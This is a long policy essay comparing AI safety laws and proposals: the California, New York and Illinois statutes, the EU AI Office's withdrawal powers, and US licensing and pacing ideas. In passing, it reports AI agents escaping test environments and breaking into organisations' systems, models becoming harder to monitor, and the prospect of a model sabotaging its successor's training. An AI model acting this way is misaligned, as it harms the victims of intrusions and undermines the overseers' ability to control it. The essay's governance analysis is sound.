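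The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The auditor must have worked with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a consulting firm that sells a developer other services could also audit that developer.

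Auditors may see the unredacted documents, although the developer can make them read on its premises and restrict their notes. They check whether the developer has substantially followed its framework and the law's rules on publication and honesty. They also assess its internal controls, including whether the senior people in charge of compliance have any real power. They do not have to judge whether a model is safe. Developers write their own frameworks, so a company with a lax one can pass.

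If the auditor finds material departures from the rules, the report describes and explains each one and recommends improvements. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The attorney general can then sue for up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations. The act does not require the developer to follow the recommendations or to hold back a model in the meantime. State officials can ask for the report, but the developer may redact their copy too, whereas SB 1047 would have given the attorney general the full version.

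The audits should still help, because an attorney general rarely knows what happens inside an AI company. From 2028, an auditor who has examined the company will have to describe its failures in a signed report.

| | Who it covers | What developers publish | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty | Can anyone stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 1047** (vetoed) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Safety protocol and audit report, both redacted | 72 hours | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, if there is harm or an imminent threat | Yes, a court, if the attorney general asks |
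| **SB 53** | Mainly developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue over $500 million | Framework, and risk summaries with each new model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | No express power |
| **RAISE Act as first passed** | Developers that have spent over $100 million on training frontier models | Redacted safety protocol | 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million | Yes, a court, if the attorney general asks |
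| **RAISE Act from 2027** | As SB 53 | As SB 53, in more detail | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million | No express power |
| **SB 315** | As SB 53 | As SB 53, plus a redacted audit report | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million | No express power |

The revenue test leaves out a company that raises billions from investors and sells almost nothing. That company would still have to report incidents, but the main penalties in all three current laws apply only to large developers.

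### A company that breaks its own rules

Suppose a large developer's framework promises that the company will not release a model that could help a novice make a virus until two outside teams have tried and failed to get past its filters. In March 2028 a new model turns out to have this ability. One team has finished and the other needs three more weeks, but a rival is about to launch and the company releases the model anyway.

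The developer has now violated the law in all three states. It must also publish a summary of its outside testing with the release. An honest summary would admit the violation, and the three states' attorneys general could read it on launch day. Implying that both teams finished would be a second violation.

Suppose it does. California could seek up to $2 million for the two violations. New York and Illinois could each seek $1 million for the first and $3 million for the second, for a total of $10 million across the three states. If the model earns $20 million a day, waiting three weeks would have cost the company $420 million, or 42 times as much. The laws leave unclear whether each day of sales before the second team finished would count as a separate violation. If a court decided that it did, the fines would reach $150 million, still only a little more than a third of the cost of waiting.

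The model would stay on sale in the meantime. An attorney general might use general powers to seek court orders against unlawful business practices and persuade a judge to make the company keep its promise. But the case would rest on the broken promise. If the company had made no promise, the same release would have been lawful under these acts, however dangerous the model was.

The company could also have taken the easier step of changing "two teams" to "one team" in its framework the day before the launch. The three laws give a developer 30 days to publish a changed framework and justify it, so the public might have learned of the new rule a month after the model went on sale. Such an edit would not have lifted the ban under SB 1047.

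### Money, Washington and the threat to leave

Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes state AI laws, has more than $100 million, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The fund donated to Hochul's re-election campaign. When Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's Assembly sponsor, was running for Congress, the fund advertised against him, claiming that his bill would "crush jobs". Such campaigns may deter other legislators from sponsoring similar bills, even if the targeted candidate wins.

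OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, the Daily Herald reported, and a company that sells to all fifty states has a fair reason to want the same rules in each. But SB 315 leaves every release decision with the developer, so their support is little evidence of how either company would respond to a ban.

Congress could also override state laws, which lawyers call pre-emption. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would do this for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would apply to state laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). In return, the largest developers would face audits twice a year, but House Democrats rejected the draft within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill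 Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). A Senate draft from September would also override state laws, but would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

People who want slower development would gain far more than they lost if a federal power to block a release replaced the three reporting laws. Audits alone would not make up for three years in which no state could pass another bill like SB 1047.

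Moving its head office to another state would do little to free a company from these laws. The RAISE Act applies to any model that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in New York. To escape all three laws, a developer would have to give up customers in states with more than a fifth of the country's population. Companies sometimes threaten to leave a state that regulates them, and the threat is more effective as political pressure, because a governor does not want to lose their jobs and taxes. Newsom begins the argument in his veto message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

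The states will probably find it harder to hire people who understand the reports than to fund the work. In California and Illinois, the reports go to emergency management agencies, which usually handle disasters such as fires and floods. New York and Illinois will charge developers for the cost of running their laws, which should cover the budget but will not make state salaries competitive with what frontier companies pay the same specialists. Illinois partly avoids this problem by requiring developers to hire the experts.

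### The case for disclosure first

A ban on unreasonable risk requires someone to decide which risks are unreasonable. Anthropic's biology tests stayed ambiguous even after a long laboratory trial, and a judge hearing two opposing experts would be unlikely to find them clearer. If she blocked a harmless model, people would lose its benefits without becoming any safer. A duty to report does less harm if it proves useless and is easy to abolish, and the reports give legislators evidence for writing a better standard. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology welcomed the California and New York laws as "the starting point, not the finish line", as quoted in IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

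A release ban could also give companies a reason to run weaker tests, since finding a serious danger would stop them from releasing the model. SB 1047 would have limited this incentive by requiring an annual audit and records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The RAISE Act as first passed required the records but not the audit.

This is a good case for starting with disclosure, if the information reaches people who can act on it in time. All three states exempt incident reports from public records laws. California will publish its first anonymised summary in 2027, New York in 2028 and Illinois in 2029, but Amodei's warning of September 2026 covered only the next 6 to 12 months.

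A first step does not always lead to a second. Hochul used SB 53 to replace a stronger bill, while legislators in Illinois took much of the same text and added audits to it. A legislature could write the second step into the original law so that it does not depend on later politics. For example, if an auditor found that a developer had released a model in breach of its framework, the law could bar the developer from releasing new frontier models until the auditor confirmed that it had fixed the problem. Stock exchanges already suspend companies that fail to file audited accounts. A judge would only have to decide whether the company had followed its framework, not whether the model was dangerous. Companies would respond by promising less, so the law would also have to set out which commitments every framework must include.

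## The European Union's AI Office: a regulator that can order a model withdrawn

The state laws in California, New York and Illinois leave release decisions with the developer, but the European Union's AI Act gives a public authority more power. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine it for refusing. The AI Office, a part of the Commission, handles most of the enforcement. By early December it had sent a lot of questions but had not publicly stopped any model.

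### Which models, and what their developers owe

The strictest rules for general-purpose AI apply to models with "systemic risk". SpringLex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* defines this as a risk that comes from a model's most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through the products built on the model. The Commission's examples, quoted in Fortune (2026), include biological and chemical incidents, cyber offence and loss of control.

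Since nobody can measure such a risk directly, the law uses computing power as a substitute. It presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' summary for companies. That is a tenth of California's threshold, and the EU law sets no minimum revenue. The European Commission can change the number or designate a model because of its autonomy or its use of tools. These powers partly answer Governor Newsom's objection to laws based on a model's size.

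A developer must notify the Commission when it knows it is building such a model. Article 55 then requires the developer to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains. These duties began in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market by then.

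A voluntary code of practice sets out the details, and developers that don't sign it can show compliance in another way. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Under that chapter, a company writes a safety framework, normally gives the AI Office a report on each model before release, and in many cases brings in outside evaluators. It must also report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. The Hugging Face attack, which may fall outside California's definition of an incident, could well count as such a breach. OpenAI might answer that the rules don't cover a model it was only testing, and whether they do has become the main legal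 dispute about the Act.

### From a question to a withdrawal

The Commission's powers are in Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 of the Act. Before using the powers in the first three, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer.

1. The Commission requests documents or other information it needs to check compliance, and sets a deadline (Article 91).
2. If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or have independent experts do so. It must first consult the AI Board, where the member states sit. The Commission can demand access to the model, including source code (Article 92).
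3. The Commission requests measures, such as stronger safeguards against a risk about which an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" (Article 93).
4. It requests that the developer restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it (also Article 93).
5. It fines a developer that refuses any of these requests, gives misleading answers or breaks the rules, if the developer acted intentionally or negligently (Article 101).

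Article 93 uses the word "request" even for a recall, but the fine for refusing makes the request close to an order. Read literally, the article requires an evaluation before the Commission can insist on particular safeguards, but not before it can insist on a withdrawal, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". That would be useful in an emergency, but a company could still challenge the withdrawal in court, and judges would probably ask why nothing milder was enough.

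The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the preceding year, or €15 million if that turnover was below €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined €1.2 billion, over a thousand times California's maximum for one violation.

Even a €1.2 billion fine might not make a company withdraw its main product. If the developer makes a quarter of its sales in the EU, all of them from the model in question, it takes in about €27 million a day there, so the largest possible fine equals roughly 44 days of European sales. A company that expected a withdrawal to last six months might prefer to pay. The fine is even less of a deterrent if the company is growing quickly. If turnover triples the following year, €1.2 billion is only 1% of it.

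A daily penalty would solve this problem. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments", but only in a sentence about how to set the amount, so it is unclear whether the Commission could impose them. It might be able to fine a company again for continuing to refuse. The company can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union to review a fine, but the court may increase the fine as well as cancel it.

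### What the Commission has done so far

Before August the Commission depended on companies to cooperate voluntarily. When it wanted to examine models with strong hacking abilities, OpenAI offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while Anthropic declined a meeting about its Claude Mythos model, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A spokesperson told IAPP that once the new powers began, the Commission would ensure it got access to Mythos if needed.

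The Office's powers took effect when they seemed most needed. OpenAI had recently disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and at the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Officials told reporters that both companies had informed the Commission before going public, according to Foo (2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) explains that developers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

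OpenAI and Anthropic had also volunteered documents about the break-ins, but the AI Office found them insufficient and made formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). It asked about security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape, and about outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. In November a spokesperson said the Commission also wanted to know how many incidents there had been and was asking about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

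The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by 6 December, although some news reports call this an investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin in December or January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. The Commission had announced no evaluation, measures or fine in either case.

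More than four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, the Commission was therefore still on the first step. That isn't unusually slow for the Commission, which took two years to fine the social network X after opening a case against it under another digital law. But it would be far too slow for the danger Amodei warned about.

Amendments have not changed or postponed these powers. The AI Omnibus, a package of changes adopted in 2026, delayed the rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the package also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026. The Commission's amended text marks no changes in the articles on evaluations, measures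 and fines.

The delay still shows that the Commission can change its mind under pressure. *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in September 2025 that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, opposed delaying the Act. Two months later the Commission proposed a delay.

### What a European power can reach

The rules cover anyone who puts a model on the EU market, including a developer in San Francisco or Hangzhou with no office in Europe. The Commission can apply the same limit to all rivals who sell in the EU. It has much less power over what happens before a sale or outside the EU.

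| What the developer does | Can the Commission stop it? |
|---|---|
| Sells a model in the EU | Yes, by requesting a restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Sells a model only outside the EU | No |
| Trains a model in the United States for later sale in the EU | No express power, though the developer must notify the Commission |
| Tests a model before release | Disputed, because the Act exempts research |
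| Uses a systemic-risk model for its own work | Possibly, if it does so in the EU |

A withdrawal would therefore slow development mainly by costing the company money. Its researchers in California could keep using the model and start training the next one immediately. A company might hold a model back worldwide until the AI Office was satisfied, but it could also release it only outside the EU. Meta did this in 2024 with its new models that handle both images and text, because of regulatory uncertainty.

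Internal use is a harder case. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can count as being on the market if its developer puts it into a system for the company's own use. An exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. The Act defines own use as use in the EU, so the rules may well apply if engineers in a company's Dublin office write software with an unreleased frontier model, but they probably don't if only its engineers in San Francisco use the model.

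The research exemption matters most for the summer's break-ins. It covers models used before release "for the sole purpose of research, development and prototyping activities", according to the Act's preamble, as quoted by the Hungarian data protection blog gdpr.blog.hu (2024). Lawyers cited by Constantin think this places testing outside the Act. But people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

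The wording supports the companies' reading. But the exemption ends when a model goes on sale, and the Commission could then ask how the developer had dealt with a danger it had seen in its own tests. Treating an agent as a mere research object after it has broken into somebody else's servers is also odd. If the Commission opens proceedings and a court accepts the companies' reading, the EU will have no say over the stage at which the worst known incidents began, unless legislators change the Act.

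The Commission can also influence laboratories abroad by making their own commitments binding. If it starts a structured dialogue about a systemic risk, the developer can offer commitments, and Article 93 lets the Commission make them mandatory. OpenAI could, for example, promise never to test agents without working monitors, wherever the test takes place. It could not then drop the commitment just by rewriting its own policy, as Anthropic could with its old promise to pause. The Commission can't write the commitments itself, but a developer that wants to keep selling in Europe has a reason to offer them.

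### Sixty experts who can raise an alarm

People who urge caution about AI have an official role in this system. In June 2026 the European Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, chaired by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge. Its members include Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent scientists to warn about losing control of AI, and Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research, one of the evaluators working with OpenAI.

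The panel's strongest instrument is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office. *Article 90*, in the European Commission's text, lets the panel issue one when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" across the EU, or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk. Members can start work on an alert without being asked, but a majority must approve it, which means at least 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled.

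An alert does not itself stop a model. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act, according to Agence Europe, and the Commission "may" then use its powers. On the ladder of influence, the panel is an adviser whom officials have to answer. That gives it more say than the signatories of an open letter have, and an alert is also one of the AI Office's clearest grounds for evaluating a model. If officials ignored an alert and the model then caused a disaster, they would find it hard to defend their decision.

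The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's working rules, some of which limit what the panel can find out. A member leading one of the panel's tasks needs the support of a third of the panel to request information from a developer, and the AI Office can still refuse to pass the request on. The Commission pays members for tasks the AI Office has requested, but the regulation provides no fee for an alert they prepare on their own initiative, even though an alert about a complicated model could take weeks of work by people with other jobs.

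Members cannot work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The regulation does not specify whether a contract between a developer and a member's organisation counts, which may matter now that evaluators have agreements with the companies. Members must at least publish their interests. A panel that excluded everyone who has worked closely with frontier models would know much less about what to look for.

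The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, recursive self-improvement and models whose reasoning is hard to monitor. The Commission's account of the panel, updated in November, mentions this meeting but no alert.

### Forty people, Washington and the fear of falling behind

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, and just over 40 of them work in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. METR's assessment at Anthropic took two and a half people, so if all 40 did nothing else, they could carry out 16 such assessments at a time. But they also have to read the replies of more than 30 companies and conduct the dialogues.

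Virkkunen replies that most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The Commission can also appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations, and the AI Office now has a lead scientific adviser and a tool for whistleblowers. These resources help, but checking a developer's account of its tests is much harder than reading it. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, campaign groups and researchers including Stuart Russell asked the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies declare, such as how much computing power they use. They also want the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and withdrawals.

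The United States is another obstacle, because most of the leading developers are American. President Trump has called the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence a "hoax", and in August 2025 he threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules hurt American technology companies. Withdrawing an American model could therefore lead to a trade dispute over cars or steel. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Virkkunen has acknowledged US objections and replied that the EU will keep enforcing its rules.

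European governments also worry about losing investment. The New York Times, which Uuk cites, found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation, and that the Commission was undecided about stricter regulation because other countries might not follow. Virkkunen argues that good regulation builds the trust that innovation needs. The evidence is mixed, but Fortune reported that in the week before enforcement began, the EU imposed billions of euros in fines on big technology companies and also attracted record investment in AI infrastructure, which suggests that fines don't immediately drive investors away. A withdrawal would be harder to defend than a fine, because European businesses that rely on the model would lose it while their American competitors kept it.

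The European Commission calls technical dialogues with developers its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where talks fail. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, complained after the Hugging Face attack that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. Talks can fix a problem faster than a court case, but outsiders can't see what the companies promised or whether they did it.

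The Commission could use some of its stronger powers without taking a popular chatbot away from millions of people. It could evaluate one model from each of the companies whose agents escaped and publish the findings. It could also ask a developer to switch off only a model's autonomous features for European customers until the developer fixed a specific fault. This would be a more believable threat than a recall because European businesses could keep using the rest of the product.

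## A United States regulator with power to refuse permission

The European Commission can demand that a developer withdraw a model from Europe, but it can do little about a training run in California. The US government is better placed because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are all American companies. One federal rule could bind them all, but Congress has not passed one. Federal officials test some new models before release if the developer agrees, and the developer can release them whatever the tests show. Several proposals would change this. The strictest amount to licensing, which forbids an activity until a public authority approves it.

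### What happens if a federal test goes badly

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets developers give the government access to certain frontier models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers (EY, *Trump administration executive action alert*, 2026). In May, Trump had called off signing a previous version because he feared it would "get in the way of that lead" over China (O'Brien, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, 2026). An official has since told CBS News that the voluntary framework is final (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

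Several developers had already agreed to early testing under voluntary agreements signed in May with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small group of specialists within the Commerce Department. CAISI can examine a model and report what it finds, but it does not regulate anybody.

Suppose federal testers discover on day 20 that a model can shut down a regional power grid. They can tell the developer in confidence and warn other agencies to protect their systems. The developer may then add safeguards, postpone the launch or go ahead the next morning. The order creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirements", and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) confirms that the government gains no authority to approve or block a launch. Federal testers are therefore advisers, on the bottom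 rung of the ladder of influence, whereas METR can at least publish its disagreements with Anthropic.

A confidential warning is still useful. A company that ignored one and then caused a disaster would struggle to defend itself in court, and 30 days is enough to repair many vulnerable systems. But the White House tried to keep expectations low, announcing that "we are NOT conducting oversight of all new models", which it said would be government overreach.

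Amodei wanted more from the start. Eight days after the signing, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he had called for mandatory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The essay in which he made that call, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

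### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations could not go on the American market unless its developer took part in the programme and handed over what the department asked for, including the code, training data and weights. The fine for breaking the rule would be at least $1 million a day.

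The bill requires developers to take part in the evaluation before releasing a model, but it doesn't require the model to pass. If a model did badly and its developer had supplied everything requested, the text gives the department no clear power to keep it off the market. Officials could probably delay the release by asking for more material, but that is a poor substitute for the power to refuse it. The minimum fine is also small for a successful product, at 5% of the earnings of a model that made $20 million a day.

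The bill could still lead to something stronger, because the department would have about a year to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with options including nationalising the development of superintelligence. The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

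### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's November essay contains what he calls "an early outline" of a federal law. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, describes most of it in detail:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses each new frontier model when it starts training it or using it internally, and discloses serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or testers they license, examine models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government can block a release or an internal training run.
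3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company has to accept them, as Anthropic has done voluntarily.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** After training a significantly more capable model, a company must wait before using it to improve the next one.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** A qualified agency blocks models that reach a capability threshold without matching progress in safety and security.

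Parekh thinks the second and fifth principles together come close to requiring a licence to train models, and that this is the essay's most far-reaching idea. He seems right, because an agency with these powers could have halted the training of the models behind the Hugging Face attack. California's law could not have done that, and perhaps the European one couldn't have either.

In September Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power that companies use for capability research. He now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. His proposal is nearly the same as the pause rule that Anthropic dropped from its own policy in February. A company can consistently refuse to be bound alone and ask for a law that binds everyone. But an agency enforcing that law would face the same ambiguous results from Anthropic's biology tests, and would also have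 to deal with the company's lawyers.

The speed limit is easier to apply, because an auditor can check when training ended. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), while Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself. Safety and security staff can use the new model during the wait, as Parekh notes of Anthropic's version. That exception is sensible, but it will cause disputes, because a tool that finds bugs in training code helps both safety and capabilities research.

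The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks a 14-day wait is almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that self-improving AI would need six more generations to become extremely dangerous. Waiting 14 days at each generation would add 12 weeks in total, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. These are maximum delays, because researchers would keep working with the older models during each wait.

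In his November essay, Amodei asked for somebody who could overrule him. Altman and Brockman published an essay the same day calling for shared limits on how far AI's abilities may exceed people's, but Parekh observes that they named no government role and no means of enforcement. Altman had asked for more in May 2023, when he proposed to the US Senate a new agency that would license AI above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away.

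### The AI Futures options

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which sets out four options for slowing American companies. It proposes starting with the simplest and moving towards better but more demanding ones.

The first is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones. A company might have to use all its computing power to serve customers, leaving none for training.

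The second sets minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave 5% for everything else. To prevent companies from passing off capability work as safety work, it would require them to publish the code and results of their safety research, with a few exceptions. Auditors inside the companies would check the shares, and the government would adjust them as it measured how fast models were improving.

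The third option, an alternative to the second, limits which models a company can use for AI research. The suggested rule allows only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This is Amodei's speed limit with a delay at least three times as long. It would slow research and also postpone the point at which a model could sabotage its successor's training.

The fourth option caps the risk itself. Independent assessors would estimate how likely each company was to cause an existential catastrophe, and the law might require this to stay under 1% a month. A company that stayed just under the limit would run a risk of about 11% over a year and 30% over three. Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's safety committee, puts the present risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year. If the assessors agreed with him, the cap would not slow anyone down yet. Lifland and colleagues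 offer the 1% only as an example, and the cap would have to be much lower to do what they want.

They consider the fourth option ideal if officials are competent and honest, but admit that it is the least robust if officials are not. Counting months or chips leaves officials less room for mistakes or favours.

All of these rules depend on knowing how companies use their computers. A company could respect a nine-month limit in the data centre the auditors visit and break it in another. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) therefore proposes that companies regularly report how they use their computing power and that auditors verify the reports. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) builds on this by adding a 15% cap on capability research. Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an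 intelligence explosion, a runaway process of AI improving AI, by about a year. They do not think a year is enough, and would use it to prepare something more durable.

Federal law already lets a company ask a court to overturn an agency's final decision as arbitrary, and companies would have this right under each proposal unless Congress provided a different way to challenge decisions.

| | Trigger | Who decides | Appeal | Penalty |
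|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hawley–Blumenthal bill** | Release of a model trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Department of Energy | Ordinary lawsuit | At least $1 million a day |
| **Amodei: tests and thresholds** | Dangerous capability without matching safeguards | A federal agency, with licensed testers | A defined administrative process, then presumably the courts | For Congress to set, on top of liability for harm |
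| **Amodei: speed limit** | End of training of a significantly better model | Mostly the calendar | As above | As above |
| **AI Futures: computing shares** | Being a frontier company | Auditors check, and the government sets the shares | Ordinary lawsuit | For Congress to set |
| **AI Futures: older models only** | Use of a recent model for AI research | Auditors | Ordinary lawsuit | For Congress to set |
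| **AI Futures: risk cap** | Estimated risk above the limit | Independent assessors, then the government | Ordinary lawsuit | For Congress to set |

Liability appears in the table because Amodei insists that obeying the new law should not protect a company that failed to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees, but adds that liability is not enough on its own.

### Congress and the veto

Proposals in Congress since the Hawley–Blumenthal bill have differed greatly in strength. The House draft of June 2026 relies on audits and incident reports. A Senate draft from September would let the federal government block unsafe models, and Senator Maria Cantwell published her own framework in October. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, an assessment for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) accepts that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only if it replaces state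 laws.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill, but Trump can veto it, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each house. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects this to push legislators towards a lighter law. A regulator that can refuse permission is therefore unlikely before 2029 unless Trump changes his mind. He might, since he expressed some support for a "kill switch" after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the banks, according to *White House working group on AI* (Hardin, 2026). That statement comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology.

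The wait is useful only for settling the details. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what pacing would involve, and predicts that policymakers will adopt a flawed version in the next emergency if nobody has prepared a better one.

### Whose caution counts

A law that creates an AI regulator gives power to whoever ends up running it, and they may not be cautious. Five choices in the law largely determine whether they will be.

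The first is appointment. The president normally nominates the head of an agency and the Senate confirms the choice. A single administrator can act quickly, but one election can reverse the agency's policy. A bipartisan commission of five changes more slowly, and a cautious minority can at least publish a dissent.

Term lengths and removal rules also affect how quickly a new president can choose a majority of the commission. If five commissioners serve staggered five-year terms, one seat falls vacant each year, so choosing a majority takes about three years. A president who can dismiss members at will can do it almost immediately.

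Congress can weaken an agency it dislikes by cutting its budget, without repealing any law. Funding the agency through fees from the companies it regulates avoids this, but also gives it a reason to keep those companies in business. An AI regulator would need a lot of money for salaries. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji et al., 2025) compares five American proposals and finds that most depend on a supply of people with AI skills. It also finds no agreement on which techniques reduce the risks best, which would make it hard for an agency to say what a company must do to pass.

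The last of the five is the burden of proof, which I would rank as the most important if the evidence stays as unclear as it is now. An ambiguous test would lead to release if the agency has to show that a model is dangerous, but to refusal if the company has to show that it is safe.

### Trump v. Slaughter

Congress has long protected commissioners by allowing the president to dismiss them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld this protection for the Federal Trade Commission in 1935. In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of that commission, without alleging neglect of duty, and she sued. In September 2025 the Court voted 6–3 to let him keep her out of office while it considered her case, *Trump v. Slaughter*. At the hearing that December, most justices seemed ready to side with him.

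Drafters of an AI bill should therefore assume that a president can dismiss a commissioner for being too slow. In June 2025 Trump also removed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose governing law protects its members in much the same way. The Court has suggested that the Federal Reserve's unusual history makes it a special case, but an AI agency would struggle to claim a similar history.

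A bill can keep some precautions in place even if the president dismisses the officials who favor them. It could write the waiting period into the statute, so that no official has to choose to impose it, and it could let state attorneys general sue a company that breaks the federal rule. But these measures preserve only the precautions that Congress has already written into law. The president could still dismiss an official who sees a strange new result and decides to wait.

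The default rule also matters when a commission has too few members to act. The National Labor Relations Board couldn't decide cases for most of 2025 for this reason, after Trump dismissed a member. If an AI commission were in the same position and companies could release models unless it objected, there would be no regulation. If companies needed its approval, they couldn't release any models, and a president who favours speed would have to fill the seats. The president would nominate people who share that view, but the Senate could question them first.

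### What happened to nuclear power

Supporters of a strong AI regulator often cite older regulators as precedents. In the Future of Life Institute's statement, president Anthony Aguirre asks for a pre-release review "with real teeth", like those in aviation, medicine and nuclear power. Opponents prefer to cite the nuclear precedent.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened in 1975. No plant that first applied for a licence after then produced commercial power until 2023, when the third reactor at Vogtle in Georgia started up. Applying is expensive even when the commission approves. NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work preparing one design and getting it through review. The commission also charges applicants roughly $300 an hour for its reviewers' time.

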